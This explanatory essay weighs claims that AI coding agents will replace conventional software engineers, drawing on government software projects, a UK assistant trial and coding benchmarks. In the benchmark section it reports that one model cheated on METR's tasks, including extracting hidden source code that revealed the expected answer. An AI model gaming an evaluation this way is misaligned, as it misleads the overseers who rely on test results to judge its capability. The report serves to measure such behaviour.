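# AI coding agents and the demand for conventional software engineers

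## The claim that coding agents replace conventional engineers

Coding agents are AI systems that take a task in ordinary words, edit a program's files, run the code and its tests, and repeat until they judge the task done. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub each released one in the first half of 2025. Some engineers and executives argue that these agents can do most of the simple and medium-sized software work that companies pay for, and that most of the engineers who do that work are therefore no longer needed. Others accept the first claim but reject the second, which also depends on assumptions about what else engineers do, what happens to a program after its first release, and how much more software organisations buy once it gets cheap.

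### How supporters put it

In June 2026 Christian Klein, the chief executive of SAP, told the Australian Financial Review there was a chance that in three to four years there would be "actually no one developing software inside SAP any more", according to Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI* (2026). SAP makes the software that thousands of large companies use to run their pricing, purchasing and logistics. In January 2025 Klein had still expected developers to keep a changed role while AI tools handled 80% of coding, according to TechBriefly (2026).

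Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a nearer date at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. He said that AI might be six to twelve months away, or January 2027 at the latest, from doing most, maybe all, of what software engineers do from start to finish. He began the forecast with "I think… I don't know…". Rahul M (2026) includes this hedge in the text of *'We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do'* but omits it from the headline.

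Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's agent Claude Code, argues from personal experience. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, quotes Cherny as saying he had made no edits by hand for more than two months and had submitted 49 sets of changes in two days, all written by the model. Cherny put the share of code written by AI across the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%", while an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan 70% to 90%. Munis (2026), in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, reported that by February Cherny was suggesting the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of 2026.

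These speakers have products to sell, and they are talking about software engineering in general. An older, narrower version of the claim is harder to dismiss. In *AI is not the engineer we wanted*, Calçado (2025) mocks people who announce the death of the software developer, but concedes one large exception for subscription business software, internal tools, and other products that are mainly screens in front of a database. Calçado thought that, given the right reusable components, even a year-old model could do the work of a mid-level developer on such products. On this view, models could do the work because twenty years of ready-made parts had left little engineering in it, even though the models of early 2025 were not competent engineers.

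Among the opponents, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) hold in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that agents compress the execution stage of the job but leave the decisions before it and the delivery after it. Alexis Le Quoc, the chief technology officer of Datadog, which sells tools for monitoring software, grants that agents dramatically speed up development. But he maintains in Business Standard's *Coding agents won't replace software engineers* (2026) that people remain essential for managing complexity, security and team-level work. Schwab (2025) points out in *Why We've Tried to Replace Developers Every Decade* that business leaders have heard the promise of replacing developers about once a decade since COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960.

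### What conventional software engineering covers

Conventional software engineering means using known techniques to build and run ordinary business software: forms, databases, reports, internal tools and links between systems. Adventures in Nodeland, a software development blog, gives typical examples, such as a claims-processing system at a large insurer, production tracking for a local manufacturer, a restaurant's reservation system and an accountant's client portal. It does not include designing a new database engine or an aircraft's control software.

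A local council website where residents apply for parking permits can represent the whole class. The resident fills in a form with their name, address and vehicle, and uploads a scanned proof of residence. The software checks that the entries are in the right format, such as a real postcode. It then applies the council's rules, checking whether the address is inside the permit zone and whether the household already holds two permits. It stores the answers in a database and adds the case to a queue, where a caseworker approves or refuses it.

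Almost nothing in the permit form is new. Calçado describes the packaged programs of the 1990s as forms for entering and searching records, so alike underneath that a video-rental program differed little from one for a bed-and-breakfast. The permit form closely resembles an insurance claim. Its builders would also buy difficult parts like payment and login from companies such as Stripe and Auth0, which sell them as services that a program can call. The developer would mostly write the code that applies the council's rules and connects the components.

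Yet the code is only part of what somebody has to get right. Applicants who use screen readers must be able to fill in the form. The council has to decide how long it keeps the scanned documents, and what happens to applications that arrive while the caseworkers' system is down. A UK central government team building the form would have to meet the Service Standard, a list of 14 points, and satisfy a panel of peers at the end of the trial stage and again before launch. Puntofisso (2026), who runs such assessments, notes in *Does AI speed up development?* that most of the 14 points do not concern technology. Alberto Chierici, in Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced*, compares writing code to drafting a paragraph, and building software to publishing and maintaining a legal or public-service system on which thousands of people depend.

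### How a coding agent works

A language model produces only text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that carries out the commands in that text (open this file, replace these lines, run the tests) and feeds the results back to the model as new input. Bhati (2026), in *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, credits a Princeton group with showing that a model solved far more problems when the group gave it better commands for finding, editing and testing code.

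Say the council wants one more question on the form, asking whether the applicant holds a permit from another council. If so, the applicant must give its number, and the caseworker must see it. An agent would typically go about it like this:

1. It reads the request, then searches the project's files for the places that define the form's questions, the database table and the caseworker's screen.
2. It writes a plan: a new field on the page, a new column in the table, a rule that makes the number compulsory when the answer is yes, a new line on the caseworker's screen, and tests for each of these.
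3. It edits the files.
4. It runs the tests, which are small programs that check whether the software still behaves as intended.
5. One test fails. Applications from last year have no value in the new column, and the caseworker's screen crashes on them. The error message goes back into the model's input.
6. The agent changes the code so that old applications show a blank, runs the tests again, and continues until they pass.

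The agent then submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that an engineer can inspect before accepting them, in a step called code review.

Steps 4 to 6 set the agent apart, and they depend on a computer being able to check much of the result within seconds, which is not possible for most office work. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune (2026) argued that automated testing is one reason coding was easier to automate than other professional work may be. But tests cover only what somebody, or the agent, thought to test. If no test had included an application from last year, the agent in the example could have stopped at step 4 with the fault still in place.

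Coding assistants came before agents. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, suggested the next line or function while a developer typed, and the developer accepted or ignored the suggestion. Later chat tools answered questions and explained errors. An engineer using an assistant to add the permit question would still find the right files, accept or correct the suggestions in each one, run the tests, read the error and work out how last year's applications were involved. The assistant shortens some of these steps, whereas an agent runs the whole loop itself and the person sets the task and judges the outcome.

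The difference between assistants and agents matters when interpreting studies, because one product name can cover both. GitHub added an agent to Copilot in May 2025, so earlier studies of "Copilot users" measured assistants. In one experiment listed in Bhati's survey, developers finished a small web-server task 55.8% faster with Copilot. The experiment tested suggestions to a person writing code, so it is weak evidence about delegating the whole task. Opinion about agents has also shifted quickly. According to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, a review from the education company DeepLearning.AI, most observers at the start of 2025 thought agents were good for routine code, documentation and simple tests; by the end of that year, companies were reporting that they had automated tasks done by senior engineers.

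### Four meanings of "redundant"

People who say that agents make engineers redundant may mean any of four things, and the permit form shows how far apart these are.

The claim that coding agents replace engineers can mean four things. In the weakest sense, an agent does a task that an engineer used to do. For example, an engineer used to spend a day adding a question to a council's form, and an agent now does it during the engineer's lunch break. In a second sense, the engineer's job has fewer tasks in it. The engineer still works for the council but no longer writes much code, and spends the time reviewing the agent's changes or settling with the caseworkers what "resident" means for a student with two addresses. In a third sense, the council cuts a post. One of the four engineers who work on its forms leaves or loses the job, and three remain. In the fourth sense, the occupation shrinks,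 and all employers together have fewer software engineers than before.

The hours that a coding agent saves may not lead to fewer jobs for engineers. Engineers may spend those hours on other parts of the same job. Cherny's team was still hiring in January 2026, although Cherny said the model was writing all of its code. The team now preferred generalists to specialists. Even if the job does get lighter, a council may keep all four of its engineers to work through forty paper forms that it never had the money to put online. If the council does cut a post, the engineer may go to a small manufacturer that wants production tracking. Adventures in Nodeland suggests that such firms could not afford custom software before and now can.

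None of this proves that the occupation will survive. The forty forms may not exist, and the manufacturer may ask an agent directly. But even an impressive demonstration that an agent can do the task doesn't establish how many engineers there will be without further argument connecting the two.

Amodei also distinguishes between automating engineering tasks and reducing demand for engineers. According to the notes on Stellar Moments, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2026 interview that there are five stages, of which only the last concerns employment: models write 90% of code, then 100%; they handle 90% of engineering tasks from end to end, then 100%; and finally demand for software engineers falls by 90%. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, thinks that technology has become better at automating tasks but not jobs, a view that Platformer contrasted with Cherny's in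 a series of interviews.

Klein said that fewer developers need not mean fewer employees, and that SAP wants product managers who can "vibe code", or describe a program to an AI tool and use the result. Under such a plan, statistics would show fewer software developers even though SAP employees with other job titles would still be producing software.

### The argument in five steps

Put in full, the case for replacement runs as follows.

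1. Agents can build most conventional software to an acceptable standard.
2. Organisations can keep that software running, and change it, with little engineering labour.
3. Employers pay these engineers mainly for building.
4. Demand for software will not grow enough to absorb the time saved.
5. Therefore firms will need far fewer engineers.

Premise 1 depends on what counts as "acceptable". A restaurant may be content with a booking page that works on most phones, while the council must answer for a form that turns away an entitled applicant or leaks scanned documents. Premise 2 covers everything after launch. The council changes its permit zones every April, the login provider retires the version the form relies on, and eventually someone replaces the caseworkers' system. Premise 3 is about how engineers spend their paid hours. Calçado's picture of developers who mostly turn business rules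 into code supports it, but Puntofisso, who thinks the work other than coding takes much of the time and effort, would deny it.

Amodei told an audience in May 2026 that companies can either do the same thing with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the resources they have (Fortune, 2026). Premise 4, which concerns buyers, holds if enough buyers choose the first option.

Each premise can be partly true, and their effects combine. The table shows the engineering hours one form takes over its lifetime under two sets of assumptions, using numbers invented for illustration. In both cases, the agent removes 90% of the building work and the organisation then commissions 50% more forms.

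| Engineering hours | Case A, before | Case A, with agents | Case B, before | Case B, with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 60 | 6 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Maintenance | 25 | 5 | 40 | 30 |
| Everything else | 15 | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| Total per form | 100 | 26 | 100 | 67.5 |
| Total after demand grows by half | 100 | 39 | 100 | 101 |

The organisation needs about 60% fewer engineering hours in case A and slightly more than before in case B. Premise 1 is equally true in both cases, and the agent is equally good at building. The results differ only because of how the hours were divided at the outset and how much maintenance the agent takes over.

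Someone can be very optimistic about agents and still reject the claim that they will replace engineers. In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Laurie Voss, writing as Seldo (2026), assumes that agents will take over the entire development cycle, including reviewing, deployment and monitoring, which Voss thinks they currently do badly. Voss also assumes that people's need for software has no upper limit, and so expects the profession to survive as the job of finding out what people want. Voss calls both assumptions very big, and adds that readers who doubt the second probably think software developers are doomed.

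There is no agreement on how far demand for engineers would fall, or when. The last stage in Amodei's sequence is a 90% fall across the economy, while Klein was describing a possibility at one company. Some firms could also employ "far fewer" engineers without the occupation shrinking much. For example, the council might keep two of its four engineers while the manufacturer and the accountant each hire their first.

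## Government software built in days or months instead of years

Much of the support for the first premise, that agents can build most conventional software to an acceptable standard, comes from stories about governments. Government software is a reasonable test because most of it consists of forms, records and approvals, and officials often publish their cost estimates. In the most repeated story, an agency turns a form into an online service in a few days instead of the planned year. This story is an anecdote, with no named form or project record to check.

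In July 2026 Nate Glubish, the technology minister of the Canadian province of Alberta, told a symposium about an employee who had learned to build software at the government's AI training academy. According to Swensrude (2026), in *Province showcases AI approach at symposium*, the employee's application completed in two minutes what the employee estimated would take up to 15 months of full-time work. The two minutes are the program's running time, and the 15 months are an estimate for doing the same work by hand. Neither figure measures how long the employee took to build the program, so the comparison is about automation in general and is little evidence of how fast anyone can now write software.

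Four questions are worth asking of any "days instead of a year" claim:

- Was the old figure a quote or a measured time? A supplier's quote includes profit and an allowance for everything the buyer has left vague. An internal estimate is a guess about a project that nobody then carried out.
- Was the scope the same? The new system may have fewer features than the planned one, or may leave out the transfer of old records.
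- When did the clock start? Teams rarely count the months they spent agreeing requirements or learning the tools.
- Is the result in daily use? A prototype can look finished before a single real applicant has tried it.

### What converting a form involves

Suppose the council in the parking permit example still took applications on a PDF that residents print and post. Copying the questions onto a web page is a small part of replacing it. A clerk can deal with a paper form that has "see attached letter" in the address box, but for an online form somebody has to decide what each field accepts, write validation rules to enforce that, and word error messages that tell residents what to fix. Somebody also has to program instructions such as "if no, go to question 9".

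Proof of identity is another difficulty. Paper forms usually rely on a signature, which has no exact counterpart on a screen. A charity volunteer raised this problem in the comments on the UK Government Digital Service's *Making all forms on GOV.UK accessible, easy to use* (2021). A developer at the service suggested that applicants could confirm a declaration on the last page instead, but added that the volunteer might need legal advice. A check against the council's address records might be enough for a parking permit, but a benefit payment needs stronger proof.

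The council also has to store the answers and scanned documents where only the right staff can open them. It has to test the pages with screen readers and magnifiers, which often handle PDFs badly. If nobody connects the form to the caseworkers' system, staff will retype whatever arrives. Janak Alford, the deputy minister at Alberta's technology ministry, describes a case like this in Info-Tech Research Group's *The Government AI Playbook That's Saving $2M a Week*. Rural residents post paper applications for an energy rebate, and staff type them into a 25-year-old case system. If a web form only emailed those staff a document, residents would no longer have to post anything, but staff would still have to type in the details. Finally, the policy owner, the lawyers, the security staff and whoever runs the website have to sign off the form, and in UK central government there is also an assessment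 against the Service Standard.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs put the cost of digitising a form at $500,000 and had hundreds still to do, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Digitizing forms and personalizing experiences for better veterans benefits management*. The fund, which pays for technology upgrades at federal agencies, does not break the figure down. But the department aimed to cut the cost of each form by at least 50% and custom code by at least 20%, which suggests it expected much of the saving to come from something other than writing less code. The $500,000 figure also helped to justify a $7.4 million investment, so the department had no reason to understate it.

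In the UK the shortage was mainly of people and budgets. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, estimated in 2021 that the 11 teams then building forms would need around 70 years to convert the existing PDF forms, whose number was growing by about 6% a year. Most of these forms came from small teams with no digital staff. The service's *GOV.UK Forms through the ages* (2024) reports that 68% of the forms in a sample it audited received fewer than 10,000 submissions a year, and the teams behind them could not justify the cost of a full digital team.

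The service's answer was GOV.UK Forms, a tool without AI that let officials who cannot program assemble an online form from ready-made types of question. In Think Digital Partners' *Government to make filling out online forms easier* (2024), the service's chief executive, Christine Bellamy, said that people could create forms with it "in minutes". Yet by November 2024, about 26 months after the first form went live, organisations had published only 87. The platform was still in a limited trial and could not yet handle complex branching, so the count is a poor guide to what it could do later. Still, it fits the view that something other than assembling the pages delayed most forms. For a simple form, the alternative to a coding agent in 2026 is a form builder that already took only minutes in 2024.

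### From a PDF to a web form

Tim Paul, head of interaction design at the Government Digital Service, tried automating the conversion step with a prototype that turns an image of a form into an interactive web version in the GOV.UK style. Willison reports in *timpaul/form-extractor-prototype* that it works on hand-drawn sketches as well as existing paper forms. A language model reads the image and lists the questions as structured data, in the format GOV.UK Forms uses. Ordinary code then generates the web pages from that list.

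Paul put the cost at about 10p per A4 page in the notes to the *Form Extractor Prototype*, which then ran on Anthropic's Claude 3. A later version runs on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5. The prototype is designed to substitute standard GOV.UK components rather than copy every box on the page, so a row of boxes for the letters of a surname would presumably become one text field.

In May 2025 Paul considered converting every document-based form on GOV.UK this way, in a post quoted in Conffab's *Could AI convert all the PDF forms on GOV.UK into web forms?* (2025). At 10p a page, extracting a ten-page form costs about £1, far less than $500,000. But the tool does not check anyone's identity, connect to a case system or obtain a lawyer's approval. Paul argues that web forms make automation and identity verification possible, but somebody still has to add them.

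The published example closest to the anecdote about the form that took days comes from a New York State team. The team used Claude Code to turn a PDF application for foster and adoptive parents into a web form in approximately ten minutes, according to ITS-HCD's *NYS Foster-Adoptive Parent Application Demo*. The form has eight steps, checks entries as the applicant fills it in, and lets the applicant add as many household members, references and past jobs as they need. The team calls it a demonstration, and its feature list doesn't include a login, a database or a link to the caseworkers who would assess the family. Applicants get their copy from a print-friendly page.

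Finishing in ten minutes also depended on years of earlier work. New York already had a library of tested, accessible page components, and the team gave the agent a service for looking up how each one works. Gustafson, in *AI-assisted coding transforms PDF to web app using NYS Design System*, considers the library the interesting part and warns that AI will "amplify that mess" where an organisation's components are vague or badly documented. Calçado made much the same point about reusable components in business software.

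### Alberta's PRISM project

Alberta's PRISM is a much larger project than a form, and people use it. The fullest account is *They Said It Would Cost $54 Million. We Said “No Thanks”*, by Glubish, the minister responsible. The province's infrastructure ministry had two failing systems. One tracked roughly 4,000 government properties, worth about C$12 billion, and the other tracked the budgets and timelines of more than 500 construction projects. Some employees worked full-time copying information from one part of the old software to another. Three attempts to replace the systems had failed since 2016.

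The government then invited bids, and 13 companies responded. The upfront cost for the property system alone came to C$19 million, and customisation, data migration and implementation over four years brought the total to around C$54 million. Two deputy ministers cancelled the procurement, and in June 2025 a small team of public servants started building replacements for both systems.

Infrastructure staff filmed more than 50 hours of themselves working through the old screens. Before anyone wrote code, Google's Gemini model processed the video frames, at about one cent an image, and produced requirements, user flows and data models in minutes. Glubish says this would have taken consultants months. The developers then used Claude, Copilot and Gemini to study old code, prototype features and do routine programming, and they released updates every two weeks. Cohen McLeod, who leads the project,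 says AI made development a lot faster, "but not on everything", and that the team had to do some things by hand.

After ten months, both systems were live, 643 employees were using them, and the team had spent C$858,000. Glubish puts the running cost at roughly C$118,000 a month and projects that delivering both systems in full will cost a total of C$2.64 million. That is about 5% of C$54 million, which is why Alberta advertises a "95% cost reduction".

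These numbers imply a good deal of work still to come. The projection leaves C$1.78 million to spend, and at C$118,000 a month this lasts about 15 months:

(2,640,000 − 858,000) / 118,000 ≈ 15.1

Full delivery would then take about 25 months, a little over half of the four years in the original plan. So if the projection holds, Alberta saves around 95% of the money but only about half of the time, though it gets two systems where the plan had one. (Spending averaged just C$86,000 a month over the first ten months. At that slower rate the remaining money would last almost 21 months.)

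The C$54 million was an estimate based on bids, so nobody knows what the consultants would have delivered or when. Glubish concedes that vague requirements push bids up, because vendors have to price in the uncertainty. He also thinks the final bill would have passed C$100 million, though no one can test this. But the three earlier failures count in PRISM's favour. The realistic alternative may have been a fourth failure, in which case the estimate makes the old method look better than it was.

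The two figures cover different work. PRISM includes the construction system, which the C$54 million left out, but the first C$858,000 did not pay for a finished product. For example, the finance features that would replace the last Excel workflows were still on the to-do list.

PRISM's start date is harder to establish. Glubish dates the project from June 2025, but told the consultancy Public Digital that it "took seven years", counting the time the government had spent building up its own digital staff. That interview, Public Digital's *Seven years to an overnight success* (2026), also mentions hundreds of prototypes during PRISM, most of which the team never deployed. Alford says the ministry had taken about 5% of its workforce off other duties to experiment with AI. At a budget hearing recorded in the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Standing Committee on Alberta’s Economic Future*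 (2026), Glubish described a separate C$60 million, three-year programme to replace ageing systems and build digital tools.

It is also unclear whose wages the C$858,000 covers. Glubish thanks eight people from the technology ministry and 16 from Infrastructure by name. Dividing C$118,000 a month among the eight gives just under C$15,000 each, which is plausible for salaries and AI tools together. That would leave little for the 16, who presumably spent some of their working time on the project. Even if their time doubled the cost, PRISM would cost about a tenth of the bid.

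PRISM does well in daily use. More than 170 Infrastructure employees voluntarily attend the progress meetings held every two weeks, according to Glubish, and the team typically deals with a reported problem within two weeks.

The figures have changed in the retelling. *Alberta wants to be a model for government AI* (Hemmadi, 2026) gives a lower quote and a shorter plan. BetaKit's *Alberta’s AI push is rewriting the rules for government contractors* reports a third combination, from a speech by Glubish.

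| Account | Old plan | What Alberta did |
|---|---|---|
| Glubish | C$54 million, four years, one system | C$858,000 in ten months; C$2.64 million projected for both systems |
| Public Digital | C$54 million, four years, two systems | About 5% of the cost, ten months |
| Hemmadi | C$52 million, three years | C$2.5 million, ten months |
| BetaKit | C$54 million, three years | C$2.5 million, less than a year |

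The three later versions combine the time the team had taken so far with the projected cost of the finished project. This overstates what Alberta had spent and makes the work look complete. Readers who see only these versions would think the time saving was around 75% or 80%.

Glubish has a political interest in the story and a commercial one on the province's behalf. BetaKit reports that at the July symposium, Glubish told vendors that those who still bid at 100% of their old prices would probably get little more work from Alberta. A dramatic in-house comparison helps the province in that negotiation. Public Digital, a digital consultancy, concludes that governments should invest in internal digital capability, which such firms advise on.

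It is unknown how much of the saving came from AI, because Alberta changed two things at once. It gave the developers AI tools, and it replaced a large outside contract with a small in-house team that showed working software to its users every fortnight. The second change would probably have saved a lot of money without AI, and there was no comparison team working by hand. The government originally budgeted C$5 million for PRISM, less than a tenth of the consultants' bid, and Glubish says it considered this aggressive. The projected total is about half the budget and a twentieth of the bid. But the budget already assumed AI tools, so neither ratio isolates their effect.

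PRISM is good evidence for a modest version of premise 1, that experienced developers with AI tools can build a conventional record-keeping system that several hundred people use every day. It's weaker evidence about agents working alone, since Glubish stresses that AI did not build the systems by itself.

### Rebuilds in days and weeks

Several smaller cases report larger speed-ups, and most of them do worse on the four questions.

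| Case | Old figure | Scope | Start of the clock | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York adoption form | None given | Only the pages the applicant sees | After the state had built its components | No, a demonstration |
| Alberta subsidy portal | Time taken about 25 years ago | Rebuild of an existing system | With the old system there to copy | Not reported |
| Alberta's C$1.8–1.9 million application | The ministry's own quote | Not described | Cost includes a reusable template | Released |
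| Alameda County | Department's estimate | Same business rules, newer technology | Unclear whether setting up the process counts | Yes, two applications |
| US National Endowment for the Arts | None given | Redesign with AI features | No formal requirements stage | Called ready, not live |

*Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026), a case study by Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the subsidy portal. Developers took five months to write the portal by hand in Java roughly 25 years ago, and Alberta rebuilt it with Claude in four to five days. Alford appears to describe the same project in the Info-Tech Research Group interview, in which an employee named Chris had spent five months coding a system that was still in use 25 years later, and redid it in five days "for kicks" while attending the AI Academy.

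This is the only case in which the old figure is time actually worked, and the same person seems to have built the system both times. That makes the comparison more informative than one based on a quote. But the second time, Chris had a quarter of a century more experience and better tools, and already knew what the system had to do. Even without AI, a developer rebuilding it in 2024 would surely have needed less than five months. The rebuild was also an exercise done for fun in a training course, so it did not have to carry over the old records or pass a security review.

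In Alford's other example, the ministry had quoted C$1.8 million to C$1.9 million for an application, then released it for about C$100,000, including the cost of a reusable template. Alford says software built this way meets 99% of the government's standards at first release, compared with 40% for earlier human teams. These are the ministry's own figures. The method behind them is plausible, since the ministry put its rules on privacy, access, record-keeping and design in files that the agents read before they start, and no developer can remember a thousand pages of policy.

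Alameda County, California, reports a 13-fold speed-up. The county IT department's *AI-Powered Application Solutions* describes a set of ageing internal pages, built on Microsoft's SharePoint, that depended on one developer whose contract was ending. For each page, Claude Code analysed the old file, converted it to a modern web framework, connected it to the new data service, wrote tests and logged what it had done. One developer moved 20 pages in two weeks. The county had estimated that the job would take a team of five six months.

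The 13-fold speed-up is 26 weeks divided by two weeks. But the county also estimated that the manual work would take two to five days per component. If each of the 20 pages counts as one component, that makes 40 to 100 working days, or 8 to 20 weeks, and the speed-up is between fourfold and tenfold. The saving in labour could be larger than 13-fold, since one person replaced a planned five. It would be 65-fold if all five had worked full-time for the whole six months, which seems unlikely for a team that included a support engineer and a user tester.

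Whichever ratio is right, staff at the county's public works agency use two of the new applications every day, one to track survey maps from submission to filing and the other to manage budgets and capital projects. The IT department is advertising its own work here and wants other counties to adopt its toolkit, but it has published the toolkit, including the prompts and scripts, so those counties can try it on their own pages.

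There is less evidence for the rebuild at the National Endowment for the Arts, a US federal agency that gives grants to artists and arts organisations. In *One Developer. One Week. One Argument Settled*, a technology leader at the agency reports that a developer called Andrii redesigned and rebuilt the system for grant applicants in seven days. The article calls the new system "production-ready" and "ready to serve the public", but this does not establish that the public was using it. The article gives no earlier quote or build time for comparison, and does not state whether the agency's security staff had approved the system. The title refers to an argument about whether government can move fast, and the author helped to build the working environment that the article credits for the speed. The author concedes that complex old systems with many connections "demand careful, sustained effort".

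Alberta plans to modernise many more applications. Its technology ministry looks after about 1,280, and Alford's staff calculated that modernising each one once would take around 130 years at the old pace. The province says that doing this conventionally would cost about C$2 billion and that its tools can do it for 5% of that, in four years, according to Hemmadi. One ministry has 185 old applications that the government hopes to merge into 16. Alford wants eventually to rebuild some 200 applications in a single week. These are targets, extrapolated from a handful of finished projects to systems that are decades old and that, in some cases, nobody properly documented.

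The only work Alberta has finished at this scale is an inspection. Around 50 agents scanned 466 million lines of government code in 20 hours, first flagging known patterns of weakness, then reviewing each flag and citing the exact line. The team estimates that the same review would have taken 6.5 years by conventional means, Anthropic reports. BetaKit's *Alberta is open-sourcing its AI playbook for government* attributes the C$2 billion figure to this review, whereas Hemmadi attributes it to repairing the systems, which is far more plausible. The scan did not save 6.5 years of work, because the province had never systematically reviewed most of that code and probably never would have. It gave the engineers a list of faults to fix, and they approved every patch before it went out. BetaKit also notes that the publicity came at a good time for Anthropic, shortly after the US government had temporarily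 frozen foreign access to the company's latest models.

### The UK trial of coding assistants

The UK government reported a much smaller gain, based on developers' own estimates. From November 2024 to February 2025, it offered developers across the public sector two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist. They estimated that the tools saved them an average of 56 minutes per working day, or 28 working days a year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025).

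The sample was large, though smaller than some published totals suggest. According to Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025), organisers made 2,500 licences available and distributed 1,900. Public bodies redeemed just over 1,250, according to the UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*. Participants used only 15% of the generated code without editing it. Of those surveyed, 65% said they completed tasks faster and 58% said they would rather not go back to working without the tools.

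The 56 minutes are self-reported, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without help. The government also had reasons to like the result, since it was looking for £45 billion in savings from technology across the public sector, and the Government Digital Service presents the trial as material departments can use to make a business case for buying the tools. Even so, the trial surveyed a broad group of users, whereas Alberta and Alameda County each chose a project to write about. Glubish told Public Digital that some of Alberta's AI initiatives "didn't go anywhere", and no one publishes speed-up figures for those.

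The 56 minutes saved each day is about 12% of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, but this figure and the 13-fold speed-up measure different things. The trial tested an assistant that made suggestions to a person writing code, before the big companies released their agents, and it counted the saving against the whole day, including meetings. If a developer writes code for two hours a day, an assistant that halves that time saves an hour, roughly what the participants reported. An agent that did all the coding instantly would save two hours, or 27% of the day, unless it also took over some of the developer's other work. Alameda's figure covers a single migration from start to finish, and the agent did the analysis, testing and documentation as well as the coding.

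Alford sees a similar gap within Alberta. Alford told Info-Tech Research Group that general-purpose tools such as Microsoft's Copilot raise productivity by about 10% across the workforce, and that the tenfold gains come only where a team builds its own tools for a particular job and keeps correcting the AI's mistakes. If Alford is right, most public bodies that buy licences and change nothing else should expect gains closer to the UK's hour a day.

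## What an agent can build from a single request

Benchmarks are a fairer test of premise 1 than projects that governments chose to report, because they give different agents the same tasks and score every attempt by the same rules. On most coding benchmarks, the agent gets a single request and no human corrections, though it can run tests and fix whatever fails.

### What the best agents can do in late 2026

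METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains a common measure, the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to an agent. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than the person.

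By mid-2026 the best agents had become too capable for METR's tasks, which do not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The human completion times used to calculate them are also uncertain. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

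Taken at face value, even the lowest figure means that an agent had a 50% chance of finishing a self-contained task that would take a skilled outsider more than a working day. But METR's testers start with no knowledge of the project, so a developer who had worked on the council's permit form for years would finish the same task sooner. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, where success is harder to define.

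Two of the best-known benchmarks are now largely solved. On SWE-bench, an agent reads a real issue report from an open-source project and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Bhati recounts that in October 2023 no system could resolve more than about 2% of the issues. By June 2026, according to Agentpedia, Anthropic was reporting 95.0% for its Claude Fable 5 model on SWE-bench Verified, a subset filtered for clarity. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

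OpenAI no longer recommends either benchmark. It found that SWE-bench Verified has design flaws and is contaminated, meaning models may have seen the answers during training. It also estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An agent that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so the 80.3% must include some passes on broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were too lenient.

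The benchmark closest to conventional software uses Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building database-backed websites that a developer could well choose for the permit form. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), writing on the Rails project's website, report that Claude Fable 5.1 solved real Rails tasks in 58 of 63 runs (92%). The median run took 5.4 minutes, and all 63 cost $75, or about $1.20 each.

Agents still fail many harder tasks, but their scores are rising fast. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents complete tasks by typing commands, compared with 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own set of database migration tasks, the score rose from 42.7% to 63.9%.

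### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

A change can pass every test and still be rejected by the project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it. In an experiment published in March 2026 (METR 2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

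That half already allows for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved scored 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' ratings were 24 percentage points below the test results.

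Many of the rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the reported problem or broke something else, despite passing the tests. The jobs were small; the human versions changed about 17 lines on average. But the newest model in the experiment dates from September 2025, and each agent had one attempt with no feedback.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has since built a benchmark based on whether maintainers would accept an agent's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. A change scores zero if it has any flaw that would make a maintainer reject it. Otherwise it earns points for qualities such as readability.

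One task shows what the tests can miss. The agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others the old way. Users would see the same text, but if a developer later changed the function to save warnings in a file, the file would contain only the first line of these longer warnings. The maintainers considered this a reason to reject the change.

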